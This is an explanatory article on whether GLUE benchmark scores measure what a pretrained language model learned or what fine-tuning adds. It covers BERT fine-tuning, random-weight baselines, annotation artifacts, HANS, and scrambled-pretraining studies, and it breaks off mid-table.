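# Do GLUE Scores Measure What a Pretrained Language Model Knows or What Fine-Tuning Adds?

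## What is GLUE, and why doubt that its scores show what a pretrained model knows?

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine English-language tasks used to score and compare language models. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from existing datasets. In one task, the model judges whether a film review is favourable. In another, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in several, whether one sentence follows from another. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, appeared in 2019.

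A model is usually trained in two stages before it gets a GLUE score. In pretraining, it learns to predict missing or next words in large amounts of plain text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled examples of one task. The score measures performance after both stages, but people often cite it as evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. Critics object that fine-tuning changes the model too much for the score to show this. Defenders reply that giving two models the same fine-tuning is the fairest way to find out what each had learned beforehand.

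### One sentence pair, from input to weight update

BERT, which Google released in 2018, set the pattern that most GLUE submissions followed. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals. They also trained it to tell whether two passages were next to each other in the source text. Neither task requires people to label data, because the answers come from the text.

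Fine-tuning is easiest to follow on a single example from MNLI, the largest GLUE task. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) gave crowdworkers a sentence, called the premise, and asked them to write hypotheses that must be true if the premise is (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). One pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian," from *Slate* magazine, and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The official label is neutral, though one of the four people who checked the pair chose entailment. The pair comes from the development set, which researchers use for tuning, but a training pair goes through the same steps.

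The software joins the two sentences into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between them. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. Twelve layers then update every vector using all the others, so "dairy" can affect the vector for "lacto-vegetarian". Classification uses only the final vector at the front marker, called C.

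The head is the only new part. For MNLI, it is a randomly initialized matrix W with 768 columns and three rows, one per label. Multiplying C by W gives three scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. With an untrained head, each probability is near one third. The loss is −log p(neutral), so it starts at about 1.1 and would fall to zero if the model became certain of the right answer.

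Now the update. For each label k, the derivative of the loss with respect to that label's score is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. Here that gives roughly +1/3 for entailment, −2/3 for neutral and +1/3 for contradiction. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each row of the head changes by

W_k ← W_k − η (p_k − y_k) C

which moves the neutral row towards C and the other two away from it. The same error signal travels back through W into C, and from there down through all twelve layers to the token vectors. Every weight on that path moves a little. The head has 2,304 weights and the smaller version of BERT has about 110 million, so nearly everything that the MNLI labels adjust came from pretraining.

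Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each GLUE training set for three passes, in batches of 32 examples, which comes to about 37,000 updates for MNLI's 392,702 pairs. They started each task from the same pretrained weights, so BERT's GLUE score averages the results of separately fine-tuned models. They warn in a footnote that the vector C is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning, because pretraining used it only to predict whether one passage followed another.

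### The tasks, the score and SuperGLUE

The table gives task sizes and metrics as Wang and colleagues report them. The last column gives the share of development-set examples that have the most frequent label, which is also the accuracy of a system that always gives that label. The CoLA figure comes from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), and the others come from *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020).

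| Task | Question | Training examples | Metric | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 69% |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 67,000 | Accuracy | 51% |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | Accuracy, F1 | 68% |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | Pearson, Spearman correlation | No classes |
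| QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 364,000 | Accuracy, F1 | 63% |
| MNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction? | 393,000 | Accuracy | 35% |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | Accuracy | 51% |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from the other? | 2,500 | Accuracy | 53% |
| WNLI | What does the pronoun refer to? | 634 | Accuracy | 56% |

CoLA uses Matthews correlation because its labels are unbalanced. This metric runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores zero. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that really are paraphrases with the share of real paraphrases that the system flagged. The overall GLUE score is the unweighted average over tasks, so RTE, with 2,500 training examples, counts as much as MNLI, with 393,000. Always choosing the most common label earns an average of 42 out of 100 on the metrics that Prasanna and colleagues used, so a score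 of 80 on those metrics is only 38 points above that baseline.

WNLI's development set reuses sentences from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training data gets them wrong. On the test set, none of the original baselines beat the 65.1% accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and Devlin and colleagues left the task out of their average.

GLUE stayed hard for about a year. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight tasks. They kept RTE and a reworked version of the pronoun task, and added question answering over whole paragraphs, a test of cause and effect, and a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They received about 30 proposals from other researchers and rejected, among others, tasks that were too easy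 for a BERT-based baseline. Several of the chosen tasks have very few training examples. CommitmentBank, an entailment task, has 250, and COPA, the cause-and-effect task, has 400. As in GLUE, systems train on each task's examples before they are scored.

The human score of 87.1 comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), whose annotators had seen only about twenty examples of each task. So "above human" compared people who had almost no practice with models trained on up to several hundred thousand examples. When BERT was trained on similarly few examples, its performance dropped considerably. SuperGLUE's creators tested people themselves on some of its tasks. For those tasks, the human estimates are based on votes among five workers over 100 test items per task, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023).

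### What the benchmark was for

Wang and colleagues wanted GLUE to encourage systems that share general linguistic knowledge across tasks, and did not present it as a measurement of pretrained weights. They put no constraint on how a system was built. They even allowed a separate model for each task, with no pretraining or other outside source of knowledge, though they predicted that the small datasets would make this approach uncompetitive. On this view, the score measures how well a method transfers knowledge, and pretraining is one part of that method.

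SentEval, a toolkit from the same spring, had the narrower aim of measuring the quality of general-purpose sentence vectors (Conneau and Kiela, 2018). The user supplies an encoder, a function that turns sentences into vectors. SentEval keeps the encoder frozen and trains a small classifier on the vectors, either logistic regression or a network with one hidden layer. For some similarity tasks, it trains nothing and compares the angle between two vectors with human ratings. If a SentEval score is high, the information was in the vectors before the task training started, although the classifier still had to learn how to use it.

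Wang and colleagues gave that up in GLUE because SentEval encodes each sentence in isolation, while the best systems for inference and question answering compare the two sentences word by word. Among their own baselines, five frozen sentence encoders, with only classifiers trained on top, averaged between 58.9 and 66.2, and the best system trained on the GLUE tasks reached 70.0. The best frozen encoder scored far below the best trained system on CoLA (7.7 against 35.0) but above it on STS-B (about 79 against 74). So even in 2018, the choice between freezing and training could change which model looked better.

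BERT's results settled the matter in practice. OpenAI's GPT, which had already fine-tuned all its pretrained weights, led the leaderboard with 72.8 until the larger version of BERT scored 80.5. The gains were biggest on tasks with little training data, such as RTE, where BERT scored 70.1% and GPT 56.0%. The method also needed little compute and no separate architecture for each task. Devlin and colleagues reported that, starting from the pretrained model, any of their results could be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Google TPU, a specialised chip.

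Full fine-tuning became the default partly for its accuracy and partly because it needed no substantial extra network on top of BERT. On a task outside GLUE, finding names in text, the same team froze BERT and trained a separate two-layer network on its vectors. This scored 96.1 F1, against 96.4 for full fine-tuning, so a frozen BERT could clearly supply useful features when paired with a substantial network.

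As the procedure spread, people came to treat GLUE scores, which were meant to compare ways of transferring knowledge, as a measure of language understanding in general. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE became a marker of progress for the whole field.

### What exactly the doubt is

A GLUE task score depends on at least four things:

score = f(θ₀, A, D, O)

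Here θ₀ is the set of pretrained weights, A the architecture, D the labelled task data and O the optimisation, which covers the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the head's random starting weights and the order of the examples. The claim "this model learned a lot in pretraining" is about θ₀, but the score depends on all four.

Each of the other ingredients can change the score. For each task, Devlin and colleagues chose whichever of four learning rates scored best on the development set. Fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they also restarted it several times and kept the best run. On task data, Wang and colleagues cite work in which BERT improved on small tasks after first training on a larger labelled task. If a model trains on MNLI before RTE, its RTE score partly reflects what it learned from MNLI's labels.

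Holding A, D and O fixed removes part of the problem. If two models differ only in their pretrained weights, a reliable difference in score must come from those weights. But the difference shows how the weights responded to training, and a model might respond well because it already had the relevant ability or because its weights were a good place to start learning from. A critic would doubt that a single final score can distinguish these explanations, and nothing in the formula above suggests otherwise.

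*Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) raised this doubt soon after BERT appeared. It defined linguistic intelligence as the ability to reuse earlier knowledge of a language to adapt quickly to new tasks. By that definition, a final score is incomplete because it leaves out how quickly the model learned. The paper compares two hypothetical models. One reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples and then stops improving, while the other needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, even though it learns far more slowly.

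Their alternative, online codelength, adds up the cost of predicting each label before training on it:

ℓ = log₂|Y| − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, model trained on the first i − 1 examples)

Encoding the first label takes log₂|Y| bits, where |Y| is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs from the second example to the last. The labels take few bits to encode if the model predicts well early. In practice they retrained after large blocks of examples, since retraining after every example would take too much computation.

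Codelength revealed differences that final scores missed. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, BERT scored 86.5 F1 and a version first trained on other labelled tasks scored 87.1, but the extra training cut codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. Yogatama and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the head, which had already learned question answering from other datasets. Speed of learning therefore doesn't measure pretraining alone either. Yogatama and colleagues also found that BERT needed about 40,000 MNLI examples to get near its final accuracy, which is surprisingly many for a model that had supposedly gained a good knowledge of English from pretraining.

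Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, criticized leaderboards for not accounting for how much text each model had seen. Linzen estimated that BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and Google's T5 on 130 billion, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. T5 beat BERT by more than 20 points on SuperGLUE, which Linzen attributed mainly to scale. The ranking therefore reflected the combined effects of architecture, data and computing power.

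Linzen's other objection concerns the labelled data. Training and test examples come from the same process, so a shortcut that works on one usually works on the other. Crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction often just added "not", and models learned to answer "contradiction" when a sentence contained a negation. A fine-tuned BERT with high MNLI accuracy was also likely to label "the suspect followed the detective" as entailed by "the detective followed the suspect". BERT had apparently still learned something about word order in pretraining, since extra training examples that stressed word order made its behaviour more sensible. Its sensitivity to word order also varied widely with the random head and the order of the examples. So the same pretrained weights could look competent or incompetent at syntax depending on D and O.

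Linzen proposed fixed, moderately sized pretraining corpora and benchmarks used only for testing. Models would still need to learn what a task is, but from a separate dataset. By 2023 this concern about fine-tuning had become a standard caveat. In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) note that supervised fine-tuning skews the results and makes it hard to separate what a model already knew from what it learns during fine-tuning. They still ran GLUE and SuperGLUE, along with two other kinds of test.

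### Three senses of "the model knows X"

Part of the disagreement is about the word "knows". Saying that a pretrained model knows a simple piece of grammar, such as that English verbs agree with their subjects, could mean at least three things.

In one sense, a model knows something if the information can be read from its vectors. For example, a small classifier can tell from the model's vectors for a sentence whether the subject is singular or plural. Probes on a frozen model test for this, and so does SentEval in a somewhat different way. A positive result doesn't show whether the model ever uses the information.

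A model could also be said to know a rule, such as subject-verb agreement, if it follows the rule without fine-tuning. For example, it might give "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table". BLiMP tests this directly with a large set of such minimal pairs. But tests like this only work for questions that can be phrased as word prediction. BERT has no ready-made way to answer "neutral" to an MNLI pair, so if it fails without fine-tuning, that might only mean it has never seen the task.

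In the remaining sense, a model knows agreement if it quickly learns tasks that depend on agreement, such as sorting grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones after a few dozen examples. Learning curves and codelength are the best measures of this kind of knowledge. Fast learning can also mislead, because the model may quickly learn a shortcut instead.

GLUE comes closest to measuring knowledge in the learning sense, which is what defenders of fine-tuning usually mean. The match is loose because an ordinary GLUE score measures performance after training on all of a task's data, which for MNLI or QQP is hundreds of thousands of examples. RTE, MRPC and the smallest SuperGLUE tasks come nearer to testing learning from few examples, and Wang and colleagues included small datasets largely for that reason. A GLUE score doesn't directly test whether information was readable before fine-tuning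 or whether the model would have acted on it.

### GLUE in 2026

GLUE no longer separates the strongest models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that it did so for about two years, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) counts it as effectively solved within about the same time. Two of the most capable models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, were released without scores on either of two much newer tests, MMLU (a broad knowledge exam) and MATH-500 (a set of mathematics problems), according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). This is indirect evidence about GLUE, but developers who dropped those tests probably wouldn't keep an older and easier one.

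GLUE scores can still distinguish between small models. Encoders, which turn text into vectors rather than generate text, still do much of the everyday work of classification and search, and their developers still report GLUE scores. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.0 for an English encoder with 31 million parameters and lists 84.7 for the much larger BERT-base. It also cites a family of encoders whose GLUE scores rise by about four points with each doubling in size between 17 and 68 million parameters, but by only 0.8 points from 400 million to a billion.

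The same paper gives a good reason not to read GLUE as a measure of general quality. DeBERTaV3-base, an encoder pretrained to spot replaced words, scores 88.1 on GLUE, while BERT-base scores 84.7. But when another team fine-tuned both for document search with the same recipe, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 and BERT-base 38.9. Shtopko and colleagues attribute this to DeBERTaV3's pretraining objective, which lets the last layer discard information about which word is in each position. All four scores come after fine-tuning, so the reversal shows that even how well a model responds to fine-tuning depends heavily on the kind of fine-tuning.

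Researchers also still use GLUE in studies that are not mainly about the pretrained weights. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses five of its tasks to test an architecture. A score that mixes the effect of the architecture with the effects of other factors is less of a problem there, provided those factors stay the same across the comparison.

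It matters more in BabyLM, a yearly challenge whose main tracks limit entrants to 10 or 100 million words of pretraining text, much as Linzen had suggested. Most of the evaluation compares the probabilities of two texts without fine-tuning the model, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps some fine-tuning tasks. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, ran the official pipeline, which still fine-tunes on GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks including MNLI, RTE and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Entrants get separate results for the tests with and without fine-tuning, so they can see when a model does well on one kind and badly on the other.

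## How well does a model with no pretraining do on GLUE?

The most direct way to see how much of a GLUE score comes from fine-tuning is to leave out pretraining. A randomly initialised baseline has the same architecture as the pretrained model and trains on the same labelled examples, but its weights start as random numbers. Anything it scores above guessing must come from those examples, since it has seen no other text.

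### Random weights on three kinds of test

Samuel and colleagues ran this baseline in a study of how well a model can do with little pretraining text. For pretraining, they used the British National Corpus, which contains 100 million words of late twentieth-century British English from newspapers, novels, phone calls and other sources. Their model, LTG-BERT, is about the size of BERT-base, with twelve layers and 98 million parameters. It processed as many tokens in pretraining as BERT did, which took about a thousand passes through the corpus.

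They tested it in three ways that involve different amounts of training. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, they fine-tuned every weight on each of 14 tasks. For edge probing, they froze the model and trained a small classifier on its vectors to label words and phrases, for example by part of speech. BLiMP, which has 67 sets of a thousand minimal pairs, involves no training.

On BLiMP, the random model scored 50.0%, which is chance, and the pretrained model scored 83.4%. On edge probing, the random model averaged 73.1 and the pretrained model averaged 95.3. The probe evidently learned a lot by itself. On coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), it reached 85.6 with random vectors.

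The random model did well on some GLUE tasks but learned almost nothing on another. The table gives accuracies for four tasks, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. The pretrained model is the version trained to fill in individually masked tokens, as BERT was.

| Task | Floor | Random weights | Pretrained | Share of the gain without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 82.2 | 92.7 | 75% |
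| MNLI | 33.3 | 59.5 | 85.1 | 51% |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 63.8 | 90.0 | 35% |
| MRPC | 68 | 68.5 | 85.0 | Near zero |

The last column is a simple calculation:

share = (random − floor) / (pretrained − floor)

The floor is the score a model could get without learning to tell one example from another. This is chance for MNLI, SST-2 and QNLI, whose labels are nearly balanced, and the share of the most common label for MRPC. On MNLI, the pretrained model scores 51.8 points above chance after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning alone takes the randomly initialized model 26.2 points above chance.

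SST-2 is probably easy for a random model because single words often show whether a review is favourable, and 67,000 labelled examples are enough to learn many of them. MRPC has only 3,700 examples, and the random model did no better on it than if it had called every pair a paraphrase. If the floor were set at 50%, the random model would get credit for more than half of the MRPC gain, even though it may have learned only which answer is more common.

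Across the four tasks, the random model averages 68.5 and the pretrained one 88.2. A score of 88 therefore overstates what the model learned in pretraining, because the model could have scored many of those points without pretraining.

### Why the shares don't divide the credit

The score of a randomly initialized model depends heavily on how researchers train it. This is one reason not to conclude that half of the pretrained model's ability on MNLI comes from pretraining and half from fine-tuning.

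*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks, once from pretrained weights and once from random weights. The random version reached 61.0% on MNLI and 80.5% on SST-2, close to the figures from Samuel and colleagues. It learned almost nothing on the other five tasks. Its MRPC scores, 68.3% accuracy and 81.2 F1, are exactly what a model gets by answering "paraphrase" every time. Its F1 on QQP was zero, which means it never correctly identified a pair of duplicate questions.

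A model can learn a lot from QQP's 364,000 training examples without pretraining, though. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained ELECTRA-small, a model with only 14 million parameters, from random weights and reached 82.9% on QQP. The larger RoBERTa-base reached 76.5%. The zero in the earlier experiment therefore looks like a failure of training.

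The MNLI results vary just as widely. The shares below use one third as the floor.

| Experiment | Model | Random weights | Pretrained | Share without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel and colleagues | LTG-BERT | 59.5 | 85.1 | 51% |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base | 61.0 | 78.6 | 61% |
| Krishna and colleagues | ELECTRA-small | 65.5 | 82.3 | 66% |
| Krishna and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | 31.8 | 80.9 | None |

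Random weights may need a different learning rate or longer training, which could explain why the smaller model in the last two rows learned a lot from MNLI's labels while the larger one appeared to learn nothing. Samuel and colleagues used the same fine-tuning settings for every model, with a small peak learning rate of 0.00003 and four passes over MNLI. Those settings are ordinary for a pretrained model, which only needs adjusting, but a network that starts from random weights has much more to learn. The 59.5% is therefore best read as a minimum for what the labels can teach this architecture.

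Other architectures scored higher when trained on the same labels. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports MNLI scores of 77.3% for ESIM, a recurrent network, and 72.4% for Decomposable Attention, which has no information about word order. Fine-tuned BERT scored 84.1%. The two older models typically start from pretrained vectors for single words, so they don't start entirely from random weights. But neither had a pretrained encoder that could relate the words of a sentence to each other, and ESIM still came within seven points of BERT.

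The other problem with the shares is that the two stages interact. Kovaleva and colleagues also scored the pretrained model with no fine-tuning, so that a random head had to turn its vectors into answers. On QNLI the results were:

- pretraining alone: 52.8%
- fine-tuning alone: 49.5%
- both: 84.4%

If the gains from pretraining and fine-tuning added up, a model with both would score about 52%, starting from the 50% floor. The remaining 32 points appear only when the model has had both kinds of training. Pretraining alone was bound to score badly, because a random head can't use the information in the vectors, but there is still no sensible way to assign those 32 points to one stage or the other.

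Pretraining could raise GLUE scores partly by making the network easier to train, apart from anything it teaches the model about English. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) reports that when fine-tuning starts from BERT's weights, the loss tends to fall steadily and the model ends up in a wide region where small changes to the weights do little harm. Training from scratch leads to narrower regions.

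Krishna and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the pretraining method from the effect of a large corpus. They pretrained a randomly initialized model only on the text of the task's own training set, without the labels, and then fine-tuned it as usual. On MNLI, this raised ELECTRA-small from 65.5% to 78.4%, which is 77% of the gain from ordinary pretraining. For RoBERTa-base, the share was 88%. On QQP, ELECTRA-small did slightly better this way than with ordinary pretraining (90.7% against 90.3%). MNLI's training text is 65 megabytes, while the books and Wikipedia articles used to pretrain BERT are about 13 gigabytes.

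So most of the gap between a random and a pretrained model on MNLI can be closed without a large outside corpus. The gap may still reflect knowledge of English, since a model could learn quite a lot of English from 65 megabytes of text. Krishna and colleagues leave open whether it does. They also point out that very large models such as GPT-3 can do many tasks without fine-tuning, which suggests that knowledge from pretraining carries over.

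### Freezing the encoder doesn't remove the problem

An encoder with random weights can score nearly as well on GLUE as pretrained ones, even when its weights stay frozen and it can't learn from the labels. Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, compared frozen encoders that they had pretrained on many different tasks. Each encoder was a two-layer recurrent network with a trainable task model on top. The best ones averaged 70.4 on GLUE, and an encoder with random weights averaged 68.2. On MNLI, the random encoder scored 73.9%, and the best one pretrained as a language model scored 74.2%. The researchers called their random baselines "worryingly strong".

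The random encoder used word vectors from a pretrained network. A direct connection also passed those vectors around the encoder to the task model, which could then ignore the encoder's output if it was useless. But the pretrained encoders had the same advantages, so the small gap between their scores and the random encoder's shows how much the trainable layers could do without a pretrained encoder.

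The main exception was CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is acceptable English. The random encoder scored 16.9 and the language-model encoder scored 30.7. At least for encoders of this kind, the CoLA score reflects pretraining better than the GLUE average does.

Providing fewer labels also limits what a model can learn from fine-tuning. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) cuts the GLUE training sets to 10%, 1% and 0.1% of their original size, and also runs tests with a frozen model.

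### What the labels can teach by themselves

A model that starts from random weights may score 59.5% on a task that is supposed to require understanding two sentences because it doesn't need both of them to reach that score.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on MNLI hypotheses without their premises. It used mainly the presence of individual words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier was right 53.9% of the time, against 35.4% for always giving the most common label, even though it should be impossible to tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 55.5% with a recurrent network.

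These scores are 21 and 22 points above chance. The random version of LTG-BERT, which was given both sentences, scored 26 points above chance. It could have gained most of those 26 points without comparing the two sentences, though this doesn't prove that it used the same clues.

Crowdworkers left other clues besides negation in contradictions, the shortcut that Linzen described. Neutral hypotheses tend to add a detail or a reason, so "because" is a sign of them. Entailed hypotheses use vaguer words such as "some" and "something". Even the most informative words are fairly rare, so a classifier has to pick up many of them to do well.

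Poliak and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten inference datasets they tried, and on one of them it beat the best published system. It gained nothing on the other four, so the problem isn't inherent in the task. Newer data has the problem too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on examples written by language models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction in SNLI, the dataset MNLI was modelled on.

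Gururangan and colleagues tested how far stronger systems relied on such clues by splitting the MNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. DIIN, the strongest of the three systems they tested, scored 87.6% on the first group and 64.1% on the second. Since 64.1% is still far above chance, DIIN was probably doing more than spotting give-away words. It may have used other shortcuts, though, which Gururangan and colleagues warn could remain in the harder examples.

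### HANS, a test for shortcuts that use both sentences

Some shortcuts do compare the two sentences, but very crudely. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to detect three of them. A model that uses the lexical overlap shortcut answers "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The subsequence shortcut also requires those words to appear in an unbroken string, and the constituent shortcut requires that string to be a complete grammatical unit.

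The premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" doesn't entail the hypothesis "The lawyer danced", because it was the senator who danced. But "the lawyer danced" appears word for word in the premise, so a model that relies on the subsequence shortcut will answer "entailment". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so either "neutral" or "contradiction" would count as correct.

HANS pairs such items with others where the shortcut works, such as "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", which entails "Tourists helped the lawyer". It has 30,000 items, half of each kind. A model that always follows the shortcuts gets half of them right and scores 50%. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50%, so telling the two apart requires a separate score for each label.

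MNLI has few training examples that would teach a model to avoid these shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 1,274 training examples that fit the subsequence shortcut and 72 that contradict it, so the shortcut gives the right label about 95% of the time when it applies. For lexical overlap, the counts are 2,158 and 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could label them correctly by learning another shortcut, about negation.

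After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT was nearly always right on HANS items where the answer was entailment, but did far worse than chance overall on the other items. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like Linzen's example of the suspect and the detective. Linguists who took the test scored 97% and crowdworkers 76%, with about the same accuracy on both labels.

Ignorance of English grammar is an unlikely explanation for BERT's 0%, because other experiments had found that the same pretrained model did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen argue that BERT most likely still had this information after fine-tuning but had not learned from MNLI how to use it for inference. If they are right, results after fine-tuning can understate what a model learned in pretraining as well as overstate it.

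They then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training set, and BERT did very well on HANS. Linzen took this kind of improvement as a sign that BERT had learned about word order in pretraining. But ESIM, which had no pretrained encoder, also did very well after the same extra training. So the improvement alone can't show whether BERT used what it learned in pretraining or learned the patterns from the new examples.

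### The same pretrained weights, a hundred times

The HANS result above came from fine-tuning BERT once. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times from the same pretrained weights, changing only the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models performed almost identically on MNLI, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of models agreed on 93% of examples on average. Their accuracy on HANS varied widely, ranging from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps, with an average of 19%. On sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", paired with "The doctors saw the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

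So neither an MNLI score nor a single HANS result reliably measures what a model learned about grammar in pretraining. But some failures were consistent across runs. No run got more than 4% right on passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers".

### Pretraining also affects which shortcuts a model learns

So far, shortcuts have seemed to come from fine-tuning. A defender of GLUE could reply that every model trains on the same MNLI labels, so if some models rely on a shortcut less than others, the difference may come from pretraining.

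The first HANS experiments offered some support for this. BERT did badly, but it did noticeably better on lexical overlap and constituents than the three models without a pretrained encoder. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen said they could not rule out pretraining as the reason, but BERT also had a different architecture. SPINN, a model without a pretrained encoder that receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence as input, did slightly better than BERT on subsequences.

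Samuel and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they kept the architecture, corpus and fine-tuning settings the same. After fine-tuning on MNLI, LTG-BERT scored 49.7% on HANS without pretraining and 64.4% with it. That difference alone isn't very informative, since the model without pretraining was also much worse at MNLI. Two pretrained versions with practically the same MNLI accuracy, 85.1% and 85.2%, are more informative to compare. The first, trained to fill in whole spans of masked text, scored 65.6% on HANS. The second, trained to fill in single tokens and to judge whether two passages came from the same document, scored 60.5%.

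A model can often tell whether two passages belong together by comparing their topics. This may have taught the second version to pay too much attention to shared words, though Samuel and colleagues did not test that explanation. In another version, they replaced the document task with judging whether two passages were in the right order, which a model can't do by comparing topics. That version scored 64.2% on HANS, about the same as the model with no second task.

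The amount of pretraining mattered too, and it affected HANS more than MNLI, the GLUE task. Pretraining LTG-BERT for the usual number of steps instead of a quarter of them raised its score from 83.8% to 85.1% on MNLI and from 58.6% to 64.4% on HANS.

Krishna and colleagues found a similar effect without looking at shortcuts in particular. When they compared a model pretrained only on MNLI's text with one pretrained on books and Wikipedia, exactly one of the two was right on 14.8% of MNLI examples. For two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights, the figure was between 6% and 7%. The four-point difference in accuracy between the two models accounts for less than half of the 14.8%. The pretraining text still influenced which examples a model got wrong after fine-tuning on all 393,000 labelled pairs.

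Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned each version of LTG-BERT five times, and the gap on HANS between 60.5% and 65.6% is much larger than the variation between those runs. But they pretrained each version only once, so some of the gap could be due to chance in pretraining.

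## What happens when the pretraining text is scrambled or artificial?

A randomly initialized baseline shows how well a model can do with labelled examples and no pretraining, but not which features of the pretraining text improve the score. To find out, researchers have damaged the text in controlled ways. For example, they can shuffle the words within each sentence, which destroys their order but keeps the same words together. If a model pretrained on that text still does well on GLUE, a high score is poor evidence that a model learned English word order in pretraining.

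In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model closely related to BERT, on 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia. They repeated the pretraining on scrambled versions of the same text, with the same number of updates, and then fine-tuned every model on labelled examples in normal word order.

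### One sentence under each treatment

In the strongest shuffle, every word moved from its original position. In the weaker ones, blocks of two, three or four neighbouring words moved as units, along with any single words left over. Each sentence had one fixed shuffled version.

| Treatment | What the model saw in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Normal | All species of "Datura" are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers. |
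| Single words shuffled | seeds and species of poisonous, "Datura" their are All flowers. especially |
| Blocks of two | "Datura" are especially their flowers. seeds and of All species poisonous, |
| Blocks of three | especially their seeds flowers. "Datura" are poisonous, All species of and |
| Blocks of four | flowers. poisonous, species of "Datura" are All especially their seeds and |
| Frequency only | Words picked at random from the whole corpus, common ones more often |
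| No positions | The normal sentence, without information about where each word stands |
| Random weights | Nothing |

The last three are controls. The frequency-only text is the same size as the original, but its words no longer occur together as they do in real sentences. The model without positions receives each sentence as an unordered collection of tokens in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

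### Scores after normal fine-tuning

The table gives accuracies on six GLUE tasks and PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. PAWS's creators made many of the pairs by swapping words, so a model that ignores order should do badly. The last column shows how much of the benefit of normal pretraining survived the shuffling:

share kept = (shuffled − random weights) / (normal − random weights)

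| Task | Normal | Words shuffled | Frequency only | No positions | Random weights | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 91.3 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 81.5 | 98% |
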